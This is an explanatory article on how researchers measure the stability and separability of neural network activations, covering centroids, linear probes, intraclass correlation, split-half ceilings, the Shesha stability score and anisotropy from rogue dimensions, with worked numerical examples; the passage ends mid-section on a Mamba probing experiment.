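# Stability and Separability of Internal Representations in Neural Networks

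## What are activations, centroids and probes?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in numbers and produces new ones. Researchers study what happens between input and output by recording these intermediate numbers and comparing them across many inputs. They often look at two properties, stability and separability. Stability is how little the numbers change when something else changes, such as when one photograph of a cat replaces another. Separability is how well the numbers can be used to distinguish one kind of input from another, such as cats from dogs. A network can have either property without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because researchers measure both from the same recordings.

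### From an input to a single vector

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. This list is a vector, so a layer with d outputs places each input at a point in d-dimensional space, with the numbers as coordinates. A layer's representation of a set of inputs consists of its activations for all of those inputs.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer therefore adds to the vector and does not replace it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

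h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector by itself. To get a sense of scale, take Gaperon, the language model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A sentence of ten tokens leaves behind 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers.

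That is too many to compare directly, and sentences differ in length, so researchers pick a layer and reduce its token vectors to one. This step is called pooling. The simplest rule takes the vector of the last token. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last position has access to the whole input. Another rule takes the average over all T tokens, (h₁ + … + h_T)/T. A third takes the largest value of each coordinate. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that an average dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, while a maximum preserves it but reacts strongly to outliers. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 pooling rules. Two studies of the same model and the same sentences may analyze rather different vectors if they pool differently.

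Image networks need a similar reduction. A convolutional network produces a grid of values for each channel (roughly, one channel per learned visual pattern), and averaging over the grid leaves one number per channel. For a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and treats them as tokens, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses the first token's vector. In image classifiers, the penultimate layer is a natural choice to study. The final layer only computes weighted sums of the penultimate activations and converts them into probabilities, so the information the network uses to distinguish the classes must be available in the penultimate layer in a simple form.

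### Centroids, distances and spread

A category, or class, is a group of inputs that share a label chosen by the experimenter. The label may be one the network learned to predict, such as "cat" or "dog", or one that wasn't used explicitly in its training, such as "true statement" or "false statement".

This invented example uses activations with two coordinates to show the arithmetic. A layer gives the four inputs of category A the activations (0, 0), (4, 4), (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the four inputs of category B the activations (4, 1), (8, 5), (7, 2) and (5, 4).

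The centroid of a category is the average of its activations, which is (2, 2) for A and (6, 3) for B. The vector from A's centroid to B's, (4, 1), is the difference-of-means direction. Its length is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the centroids, √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1.

Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two vectors point from the origin, ignoring their lengths. It is defined as cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where a·b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. For the two centroids, the cosine similarity is 18/√360, or 0.95, so they point in almost the same direction even though they lie 4.1 units apart. This is a small example of the problem posed by anisotropy, the tendency of activations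 to point in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

Distances between points and angles between vectors both stay the same under rotation, which makes them suitable measures for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the weights that act on it, without changing the model's behavior. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything.

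Centroids don't show how far the examples scatter around them. Covariance describes this scatter, called the within-class spread. The variance of one coordinate is its average squared deviation from the centroid. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, which is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. In category A, each coordinate has variance 2.5 and the covariance is 1.5, so the points scatter in every direction, but mostly along the rising diagonal. The points in category B scatter in the same way. For d coordinates, these values form a d × d table called the covariance matrix. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, average the matrices of the two categories, weighting each by its share of the examples, to get a single within-class covariance Σ.

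### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network, whose weights stay frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard form: the network turns an input x into an activation at layer ℓ, and the probe maps that activation to a property z, such as a word's part of speech. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) attaches probes to successive layers of image classifiers and compares the probes to thermometers, because they take readings at many places without changing what they measure.

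A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, w·h + b, and assigns the input to one category if the sum is positive and to the other if it is negative. The boundary between the two categories is a straight line in two dimensions and a plane in three. With more than two categories, the probe computes one weighted sum for each and assigns the input to the category with the largest sum.

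An obvious choice for the weights is the difference-of-means direction, which in the example gives every point the score 4x + y. Category A then scores 0, 7, 13 and 20, and category B scores 17, 24, 30 and 37, so the two sets overlap. The weights (2, −1) do better: A scores −1, 0, 4 and 5, B scores 6, 7, 11 and 12, and a cut at 5.5 sorts all eight points correctly. These weights count the second coordinate against B even though B has the higher average on it, but they largely cancel the scatter along the diagonal that both categories share. The Fisher discriminant makes this correction systematically. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ, w = Σ⁻¹(μ_B − μ_A), where μ_A and μ_B are the centroids, and so gives less weight to directions in which the examples of a category vary a great deal. For these points it gives weights proportional to (17,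 −7), close to (2, −1). Sadeghi and Becker accordingly describe the best probe as tilted away from the line that joins the centroids.

The toy example used the same eight points to choose the weights and to score them, which would be a serious error in a real experiment. In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) used 40 sentences, 20 literal and 20 idiomatic, and one of their two models produces 2,048 numbers per layer. When coordinates outnumber examples by that much, some weighted sum will almost always sort the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. This is why it is important to measure held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples that the probe did not see in training. Bollepally and colleagues kept 15 coordinates per layer and used five-fold cross-validation, which here means fitting the probe on 32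 sentences, scoring it on the other 8, and repeating until each sentence has been held out once.

An accuracy also has to be compared with the level expected by chance. This is 0.5 for two categories of equal size and 0.1 for ten. It is higher when the categories are unequal. If 90 of 100 photographs show cats, a rule that labels everything "cat" is right 90% of the time without using the activations. Researchers can also estimate chance directly by shuffling the labels at random, which removes any real link between labels and activations, then repeating the whole procedure and measuring the accuracy. Both Bollepally and colleagues and *StateSwap* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, include such a check.

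Unlike accuracy, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies. It is the probability that a randomly chosen example of the target category scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The eight points form 16 pairs of one A and one B. The difference-of-means scores put B above A in every pair except one, where B scores 17 and A scores 20, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. The weights (2, −1) give an AUROC of 1.

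### Two properties, four combinations

Separability here means how well a specified kind of classifier tells categories apart on held-out activations. The kind of classifier must be specified because the result can depend on it. For example, if one category fills a disc and the other forms a ring around it, their centroids coincide and no straight line divides them, but a probe that can draw a circle separates them completely. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which studies true and false statements, fits both a linear probe and a small neural network, partly because earlier work disagreed about which was needed.

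Stability is how little a representation varies under a specified change. For now, that change is replacing one example with another from the same category, so a stable category has little within-class spread. A category can be stable or unstable, and separable or inseparable from others, which gives four possible combinations.

| | A straight line separates the categories | No straight line separates them |
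|---|---|---|
| **Little spread within each category** | Tight and apart: two coins at opposite ends of a table | Tight and overlapping: two coins in the middle of the table, one nearly on top of the other |
| **Wide spread within each category** | Scattered but separable: two long parallel streaks of sand with a narrow clear strip between them | Scattered and mixed: black and white sand strewn over the whole table |

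Here, "tight" means small relative to the table top. The overlapping coins are not tight relative to the gap between their centroids. Much of the confusion between the two properties comes from this choice of comparison. An average cosine similarity of 0.99 within a category suggests a well-defined category, but if the similarity between categories is also 0.99, the categories overlap like the two stacked coins. In the sand example, two points from the same streak can lie much farther apart than two points on either side of the strip, so a measure based on average distance may register hardly any structure even when a linear probe makes no mistakes.

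### What "stable" can mean

When researchers call a representation stable, they may have in mind any of at least five kinds of change, including the replacement of one example with another.

- The activations are similar across examples of a category. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies the word in this spirit to groups of internal features that the study first identifies on one set of words and then checks for activity on unseen words of the same part of speech.
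- The activation of one input survives a paraphrase or added noise. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, ask a model for the same fact in other words, formats, contexts and languages. They remove the shift that all facts undergo together, measure how far each fact's average activation still moves, and divide by the typical distance between two different facts. A result of 1 means that rewording moved the fact as far as the distance to another fact. For models that handle images and text, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) compares activations before and after a change to the input by cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.
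- The finding comes out the same with another sample of inputs. *HOLE* (2025), which studies how activations cluster, repeats an analysis on ten random draws of images to check this.
- The pattern persists from layer to layer. Bollepally and colleagues speak of category information as stable when it stays linearly decodable through the later layers. That is a statement about the accuracy of a fresh probe at each layer, and the direction that separates the categories could still turn from one layer to the next.
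- The representation survives further training. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) examines this case by probing a family of language models during and after fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a particular task.

"Stability" also has less common meanings. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) randomly splits a representation's coordinates into two halves and calls the representation stable if both halves rank the distances between inputs in the same order. Rotating the space can change this measure, but it doesn't change Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model's judgement of a given statement holds when different statements count as "true".

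A claim of stability is incomplete unless it specifies the change, because a representation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Even under a single change, the categories can stay separable while the direction that separates them changes. Suppose that rewording the inputs in the earlier example swapped the two coordinates of every activation. The probe with weights (2, −1) and its cut at 5.5 would now put all eight points in category A and fall to chance, while a new probe with weights (−1, 2) would again sort them without error. Haller and colleagues make this distinction for rewritten statements. Testing an old probe on them measures whether the probe carries over, so they train and test new probes on the rewritten statements to find out whether true and false are still separable.

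## How is the stability of a representation measured?

A measure of stability compares activations that should match if the representation is stable. These may come from two examples of a category, two versions of one input, two halves of a data set or two halves of the coordinates. The result is a single number, which means little until it is compared with the result of the same calculation on activations that have no particular reason to match.

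### Comparing individual activations

The simplest measure is mean pairwise similarity within a category. The researcher takes n activations with the same label, computes the distance or cosine similarity for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, and averages the results. Category A in the earlier example has four points, which form six pairs. The distances between paired points range from 2.8 to 5.7 and average 3.5.

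Whether 3.5 is small depends on the distances to other categories. The sixteen distances between a point in A and a point in B average 4.7, so points in A are only somewhat closer to each other than to points in B. This comparison is even more important with cosine similarity, because anisotropy can give even unrelated points a high similarity.

A second measure is the average similarity between the activation for an original input and the activation for its paraphrase or noisy copy. The baseline is the similarity between different inputs, which is why Shi and colleagues divided how far each fact's representation moved by the typical distance between two facts. A stricter test is to count how often a paraphrase's activation is closer to that of its own original than to that of any other input in the set.

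The result also depends on how well the paraphrase preserves the meaning. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompts also stated how much worse missing a case would be than raising a false alarm. One wording compared the "cost" of the two errors, while another called a missed diagnosis several times "more serious" than an unnecessary alert. These wordings are close but arguably not identical in meaning, so a shift in the activations could be instability or a reasonable response to a different statement. Random noise avoids this problem, but enough of it will destroy any representation, so a similarity score is only useful alongside the noise level.

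### Comparing two halves of the data

Psychologists have long checked the reliability of questionnaires by correlating people's scores on one half of the items with their scores on the other half. Haxby and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, applied a similar idea to brain activity. They scanned six people who were looking at pictures from eight categories, including faces, cats, houses and shoes. The scanner measured responses in many small volumes of tissue, called voxels, so each category produced a vector of responses, much like an activation vector in a neural network. For each person, they computed one pattern per category from the even-numbered scanning runs and another from the odd-numbered runs. They correlated the even-run patterns with the odd-run patterns, both within a category (faces with faces)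 and between categories (faces with houses).

The between-category correlation is a necessary baseline because some voxels may respond strongly to any picture and others to hardly any. The patterns for faces and houses would then correlate even if the region carried no information about category. Suppose the patterns for faces in the even runs correlate at 0.90 with those for faces in the odd runs. If they also correlate at 0.90 with the patterns for houses, the high correlation only reflects what all the pictures have in common. If they correlate at 0.30 with the patterns for houses, the face pattern is both reproducible and specific to faces.

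For a neural network, the researcher randomly splits the examples of each category in half, computes a centroid from each half, and compares the centroids in the same way. One split isn't enough when there are few examples. If one half of category A contains (0, 0) and (4, 4) and the other contains (3, 1) and (1, 3), both centroids are at (2, 2). If the halves are instead (0, 0) with (3, 1) and (4, 4) with (1, 3), the centroids are at (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 3.5). These are 3.2 apart, not much less than the 4.1 between the centroids of A and B. Averaging over many random splits makes the result depend less on chance.

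Split-half comparison can also use distances between inputs instead of centroids. A representational dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between every pair of inputs or categories. The researcher computes one table from each half of the data and correlates the matching entries, usually with Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the distances have the same order in both tables and −1 if the order is reversed. This method tests whether the arrangement persists even when individual positions move. For example, if every activation shifted by the same vector, all Euclidean distances would stay the same.

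The entries of the two tables must correspond, however. If the two halves contain different photographs, the first rows of the two tables describe different pictures, and a correlation between the tables is meaningless. Raju therefore requires repeated observations of the same conditions, such as several photographs of each object, split between the halves. *Shesha* (Raju, 2026) also provides a Python package of stability measures. Its documentation, *Core API*, lists a sample-split function that draws random subsets of the inputs, each containing 40% of them by default, and correlates their distance tables. The function takes only a matrix of activations, with no labels to show which rows belong together, so a user should check how it pairs the rows before relying on its score.

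### Closeness and reliability

The measures so far mostly concern closeness: how near two activations are. Reliability compares the scatter within categories with the differences between them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) makes this comparison for a single number, such as one coordinate or the output of a probe:

ICC = between-category variance / (between-category variance + within-category variance).

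The between-category variance measures how much the category averages differ, and the within-category variance measures how much examples scatter around their own category's average. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the expected correlation, across many categories, between two randomly chosen examples of the same category. It is near 1 when one example is a good predictor of another in its category, and near 0 when knowing the category hardly helps to predict an example's value.

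The closeness of a layer's values doesn't determine how reliably they distinguish categories. Suppose that a layer produces one number per input and that the numbers average 10. If the between-category variance is 0.0001 and the within-category variance is 0.01, nearly every value falls between 9.7 and 10.3. But the ICC is only 0.0001/0.0101, or about 0.01, because the category averages typically differ from the overall average by only 0.01, while examples typically differ from their category average by 0.1. If the variances are instead 4 and 1, the values spread from roughly 5.5 to 14.5, yet the ICC is 4/5, or 0.8. An ICC therefore doesn't show whether activations are close, and an average similarity doesn't show whether they reproducibly distinguish categories.

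An ICC therefore partly measures separability, because it can be high only if the categories differ along the number being measured. It also depends on which categories the researcher includes. For example, adding photographs of spreadsheets to a study of cats and dogs could raise the ICC without changing the activations for any cat photograph.

Applying the ICC one coordinate at a time can also be misleading. In the earlier example, the estimated ICC is 0.68 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second. (Both estimates subtract the part of the gap between centroids expected from random scatter.) Yet the probe with weights (2, −1) uses the second coordinate to cancel the scatter that both coordinates share, so discarding that coordinate as unreliable before fitting a probe would have made this pair of categories harder to separate.

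*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) uses a related score, the variance ratio, which divides the variance between centroids by the total variance, with each summed over all coordinates. It doesn't subtract the gaps between centroids that scatter produces, so it is above zero even for random labels. With ten categories of ten examples each, random labels give an average of 9/99, or about 0.09.

### The ceiling on agreement between directions

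Researchers often compare directions, such as the difference-of-means direction before and after a change in the inputs. Each direction is estimated from a finite sample, so even two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine below 1. A cosine of 0.6 between the directions before and after the change therefore may not mean that the direction moved. The split-half ceiling is the cosine between two estimates made from separate halves of the same data.

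The ceiling can be surprisingly low when activations have many coordinates. Let D be the true distance between two centroids, V the within-class variance summed over all coordinates, and m the number of examples per category in each half. Each estimated difference contains a random error with an expected squared length of 2V/m. In many dimensions the errors from two separate halves usually point in almost unrelated directions, so the cosine between the estimates is approximately

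D² / (D² + 2V/m).

This has the same form as the ICC, with the true difference in place of the between-category variance and the sampling error in place of the within-category variance. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, each with a within-category variance of 1, and the centroids are 4 units apart. The expected cosine is 16/(16 + 81.9), or 0.16, with 100 examples per category in each half, 0.66 with 1,000, and 0.95 with 10,000. The categories are highly separable in all three cases. If the scatter is normally distributed and independent across coordinates, a probe that used the true direction would classify about 98% of inputs correctly. The cosine is low with 100 examples because the estimate of the direction is unstable.

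The meaning of an observed cosine of 0.6 therefore depends on the sample size. It suggests a real change of direction if the ceiling is 0.95, but if the ceiling is 0.66, most of the shortfall from 1 is sampling error. Dividing the observed cosine by the ceiling roughly estimates the agreement without sampling error, which in the second case is 0.6/0.66, or 0.91. If the two directions have different ceilings, the divisor is the square root of their product. This correction assumes that the ceiling and the comparison use the same number of examples. A ceiling computed from halves of the data is too low for directions estimated from the whole data set. Under the formula above, a half-data ceiling of c corresponds to 2c/(1 + c) for the full data, so 0.66 becomes 0.80. The correction is best avoided when the ceiling is close to zero, because it then divides by a very noisy number.

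The clinical study by Liu and colleagues shows where such a ceiling matters. Its prompts gave 11 cost ratios, from a missed case being 20 times as costly as a false alarm to the reverse. If a model represented these ratios on a single symmetric scale, raising the penalty for missed cases would shift its activations in the opposite direction from raising the penalty for false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that a direction fitted on one side did not invert on the other. Perfect inversion means a cosine of −1, but sampling error would keep the estimates from reaching −1 even if the scale were symmetric, so the measured cosine should be compared with the negative of the ceiling.

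The two halves must also be independent. If prompts about one patient appeared in both, the halves would share that patient's peculiarities, and the split-half ceiling would be too high. Each model in the study received 45 prompts about each patient, so all 45 must go in the same half. Liu and colleagues took the same precaution with their probes by keeping all of a patient's activations in the same cross-validation fold.

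Overlap causes a similar problem in another common check, which compares the direction from the full data set with directions from random subsets. Shesha includes a version for the Fisher discriminant that uses 50 subsets, each half the size of the full data set. The full data set contains every subset, so the estimates share part of their error. Suppose the two categories did not differ and the direction was a difference of means in many dimensions. The direction from a half-sized subset drawn without repeats would still have a cosine of about √½, or 0.71, with the full-data direction, while directions from two separate halves would have a cosine near 0. A score of 0.7 on the overlapping test is therefore weak evidence of a stable direction, although the exact baseline for a Fisher discriminant will differ because it also depends on the estimated covariance.

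### Splitting the coordinates

The main measure in Raju's *Geometric Stability*, which Raju also calls Shesha, randomly splits the coordinates, rather than the examples, into two halves. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half separately, then takes the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances and averages it over 30 random splits. A score near 1 means that either half is enough to recover which inputs are close to each other. The measure needs no labels. In a test on artificial data with 21 levels of signal and noise, it ranked the levels almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.997).

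Raju argues that this kind of stability is a "missing axis", distinct from the similarity that researchers usually measure. Raju compares it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. CKA is 1 when the representations are identical up to rotation and uniform scaling.

The evidence covers 2,463 representations of text, images, audio, video, proteins, gene activity and recordings from mouse brains. The text models are four sentence encoders, and the image models include a ResNet and a CLIP model. Only 79 of the representations are original, and Raju made the rest by transforming those, for instance by adding noise, selecting coordinates or applying principal component analysis (PCA). PCA expresses the data in new coordinates ordered by variance and keeps the first few. The relationship between the two scores depends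 heavily on the transformation.

| Representations | Number | Correlation between Shesha and CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random projections, selected coordinates or added noise | 1,278 | +0.75 |
| Original or normalized | 237 | +0.33 |
| PCA | 948 | −0.47 |
| All together | 2,463 | −0.01 |

The overall correlation of almost zero is weak evidence that stability and similarity are distinct, because it mixes positive and negative relationships and would change with the proportion of PCA representations. An earlier version of the paper called it strong evidence, but the current version relies on the results for separate groups instead. The negative result for PCA partly reflects how Raju calculated the scores. Each CKA score is an average over three reference representations, one of which is itself a PCA version of the data. PCA also puts different directions of variance into different coordinates,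 so distances computed from two halves of those coordinates can easily differ.

Raju also gives a proof, which doesn't depend on the choice of representations, that the two scores can differ. Take four inputs with the activations (2, 1, 2, 1), (2, −1, 2, −1), (−2, 1, −2, 1) and (−2, −1, −2, −1). The third and fourth coordinates are copies of the first and second. In two of the three ways to divide the coordinates into pairs, each half contains one copy of each coordinate, so the halves agree perfectly and the correlation is 1. The third way puts both copies of the first coordinate in one half and both copies of the second in the other, and the correlation is −1/2. The Shesha score is the average of the three correlations, 1/2. Raju then rotates the first and third coordinates, which leaves every distance between complete activations unchanged. CKA between the original and rotated versions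 is exactly 1, but the Shesha score falls to 1/6. In a larger artificial example with 64 coordinates, a rotation lowers the Shesha score from 0.90 to −0.01.

This establishes that Shesha measures something CKA does not, which is how a representation spreads information across a particular set of coordinates. Raju accepts this limitation and recommends Shesha for analyses that use those coordinates directly, such as removing some of them or fitting probes to subsets. The score is harder to interpret in a transformer's residual stream, where a single coordinate need not mean anything.

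The score also doesn't track how well a representation separates categories. Raju trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on ten categories of photographs with and without sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. With one setting of the method, the average Shesha score over 15 runs rose from 0.81 to 0.87, while the average distance between categories fell from 3.08 to 2.38 times the average distance within them. Test accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.6%.

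DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels, shows the opposite combination. On the same photographs, it had the lowest average Shesha score of 36 model families, 0.37. When Raju fitted linear probes to 100 random halves of each model's coordinates, DINOv2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points, the fourth-smallest of any family. The two halves of its coordinates give different distances between images, yet almost any half separates the categories about equally well.

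Across 170 image models, a higher Shesha score was associated with less variation between such probes on five of six data sets, after Raju controlled for how well each model's features suited the task. The partial correlations on those five ranged from −0.32 to −0.51. The suitability of the features was a more consistent predictor, with partial correlations between −0.51 and −0.94 on all six. When Raju corrupted the photographs in 19 ways, models with higher scores on clean images did not lose less performance. The partial correlation between the score and the loss of performance was −0.03 on one data set and +0.26 on the other, whereas a measure of robustness should correlate negatively with the loss.

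## How can activations be nearly identical and still fail to separate categories?

Two activations point in almost the same direction when the part they share is much larger than the parts that differ. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the shared part, but a classifier can only use the differences. Activations from two categories can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.99 whether a linear probe separates the categories almost perfectly or no classifier can tell them apart.

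### A shared mean and two categories

An activation h is the sum of three parts:

h = m + o + ε.

Here m is the average activation over all inputs, o is the category's offset (its centroid minus m), and ε is noise, the deviation of one example from its category's centroid. Suppose a layer has 100 coordinates, m has length 100, and the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. Two equally common categories have offsets of +a and −a along one direction perpendicular to m.

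The squared length of an activation then averages 10,000 + a² + 100, where the last term is the noise variance summed over the coordinates. The noise in two separate examples is unrelated, so it averages out of their inner product. That leaves 10,000 + a² for two examples of the same category and 10,000 − a² for two examples of different categories. The average cosine similarity is approximately

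- within a category: (10,000 + a²) / (10,100 + a²)
- between categories: (10,000 − a²) / (10,100 + a²)

| | a = 0 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within a category | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Similarity between categories | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Best possible accuracy | 50% | 99.9% |
| Similarity within, after subtracting m | 0 | +0.08 |
| Similarity between, after subtracting m | 0 | −0.08 |

With a = 0, the two categories have identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than chance. With a = 3, a probe that uses only the offset direction gets values centered on +3 for one category and −3 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, a cut at zero misclassifies about one example in 740. Yet all four raw similarities in the table round to 0.99. The earlier comparison of such categories to two stacked coins therefore holds only if the within-category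 and between-category similarities are exactly equal, which two decimal places can't show.

The shared mean has no effect on a linear probe because it adds the same amount, w·m, to every score w·h + b, and the constant b can cancel it. Cosine similarity has no such constant, so 10,000 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and is much larger than the other terms. Centering the activations, which means subtracting m from each one, removes the 10,000. The average similarity within a category then becomes a²/(a² + 100), or 9/109, which has the same form as the intraclass correlation.

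Even then the similarities are small, because the categories differ in only one direction while noise is present in all 100 directions. The similarity of a single pair has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so it is weak evidence of whether the two members share a category. Euclidean distance has the same limitation, even though the shared mean doesn't affect it. The typical distance is 14.1 within a category and 15.4 between categories.

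If V is the total variance around the shared mean m and c is the average cosine between random pairs, the formula gives ‖m‖²/V ≈ c/(1 − c). An average cosine of 0.99 therefore means that m is about 10 times as long as a typical deviation from it, and 0.9999 means that it is about 100 times as long. The average cosine does not measure how much of the deviation follows the categories.

### Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

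Trained networks often have averages this high. Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy in language models as the expected cosine similarity of two randomly chosen tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) summarizes two of the findings. In the final layer of GPT-2, any two words were almost perfectly similar. In the later layers of several transformers, random words were almost as similar to one another as two occurrences of the same word in different contexts. If each word counts as a category, this is the pattern in the table, where similarity is high within categories and nearly as high between them.

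Timkey and van Schijndel then measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine similarity between tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which all have 768 coordinates per layer. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The sum of these averages is the expected similarity. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, the expected similarity was 0.89 and 0.98 respectively, and a single coordinate contributed about 99% of it. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed vector, had expected similarities of only 0.10 to 0.13, and no coordinate contributed much more than a tenth of the total.

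Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. The most extreme one in XLNet's final layer had a mean of 180, while the other coordinates averaged −0.08. A large mean alone would raise every similarity by roughly the same amount and leave their order intact, but rogue dimensions also vary widely across tokens. When they deleted the top coordinate in XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. In layer 11 of BERT, the figure was 5%. In GPT-2's final layer, it was 82% after deleting one coordinate but only 23% after deleting three. A few coordinates therefore largely determine how cosine similarity ranks token pairs in these layers.

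Those few coordinates affect the models' predictions much less than they affect cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate this measure, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. They correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation.

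Anisotropy also occurs outside text models. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found an average similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech transformer they tested, and clear anisotropy in some image transformers. The title is stronger than the evidence, because one image transformer, MiT, was close to isotropic and another, ViT, had low similarities throughout. Most of the convolutional networks they tested were also isotropic.

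Godey and colleagues also tested whether a shared mean explains the high similarities. They cite a 2021 result by Biś and colleagues that subtracting the mean activation makes language models almost perfectly isotropic. They reasoned that if the shared mean is the cause, layers with a longer mean vector should have higher similarities. This held for most of the text models, but not for GPT-2 or some speech models. The test is weak, however, because similarity depends on the length of the mean relative to the spread around it, and both can grow as vectors lengthen with depth. Centering the activations and measuring again, as Biś and colleagues did, tests the explanation directly.

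### What centering and standardizing repair

Centering removes the mean of a rogue dimension but not its variance. Suppose one coordinate in the example with a = 3 had a noise variance of 10,000 instead of 1. After centering, most similarities would be near +1 or −1, depending on whether the two inputs fell on the same side of the mean in that coordinate, and the difference between +0.08 and −0.08 would be lost. Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which would give the outlier the same variance as the other 99.

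Standardizing works this well only because each rogue dimension is a single coordinate. If a rotation spread the outlying direction over all 100 coordinates, they would have similar variances and rescaling them would achieve little. Timkey and van Schijndel report that standardizing brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity on real models. It also removed most of an apparent decline in quality in the later layers, which suggests that the decline came from the measure.

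Neither operation changes which categories a linear probe could separate, since the probe's weights and constant can undo both. They can still change what a probe learns in practice, because training by small steps is slow when one direction is thousands of times larger than the rest.

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a finer version of the decomposition to real language models. They studied words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", in six models from two families. To keep rogue dimensions from dominating the results, they divided every coordinate by its standard deviation. They then split each word's average activation in each class into a grand mean, a part specific to the word, a part specific to the class (noun or verb), and an interaction specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb. They did the same for nouns used as subjects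 and as objects.

With the grand mean removed, class accounted for only 1% to 3% of the variation among tokens, compared with 19% to 38% for the word and 56% to 72% for the particular context. Classes can be easy to separate even when they account for little of the variance. In a version of the toy example with 768 coordinates, an offset of a = 3 would account for 1.2% of the variance and allow 99.9% accuracy.

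Houghton and colleagues found further evidence of this with probes. They removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a separate probe for each word to distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses. In the last layer of the largest model in each family, held-out accuracy averaged 90% and 94%, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 50%. For subjects and objects, the accuracies were 80% and 84%. The classes therefore remained easy to separate without the direction that accounts for their average difference.

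Raw cosine similarity is sometimes good enough to tell words apart, even in a model with extreme rogue dimensions. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) tested the speech model XLSR-53. In its layer 23, the largest coordinate mean was 28,145, while the median across coordinates was −473. They took 300 recordings of spoken Spanish words and searched 1,000 sentences for each word, aligning the recording with each sentence by the cosine similarity of their activations. With the best layer, an average of 5.5 of the top ten sentences contained the word. With standard acoustic features, which describe the sound spectrum without a trained network, the average was 1.7. Both figures count the sentence the recording came from, and excluding it gives a fairer comparison of 4.5 against 0.7.

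The search also worked in the last layers, where the similarities hardly varied. A search depends only on the order of the similarities, which can be informative even when they all lie within a thousandth of one another. In the toy example with a = 3, the raw similarities differ by only 0.0018 between the two kinds of pair, but that is about 1.3 times the standard deviation of similarities within a category (about 0.0014).

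### A probe that gave every sentence the same label

A 2026 experiment with Mamba seems to show the opposite, with nearly identical activations and a probe that learned nothing from them. Mamba is a language model that uses no attention. It keeps a state of fixed size, which it updates at each token by the rule

s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + B(t) u(t),

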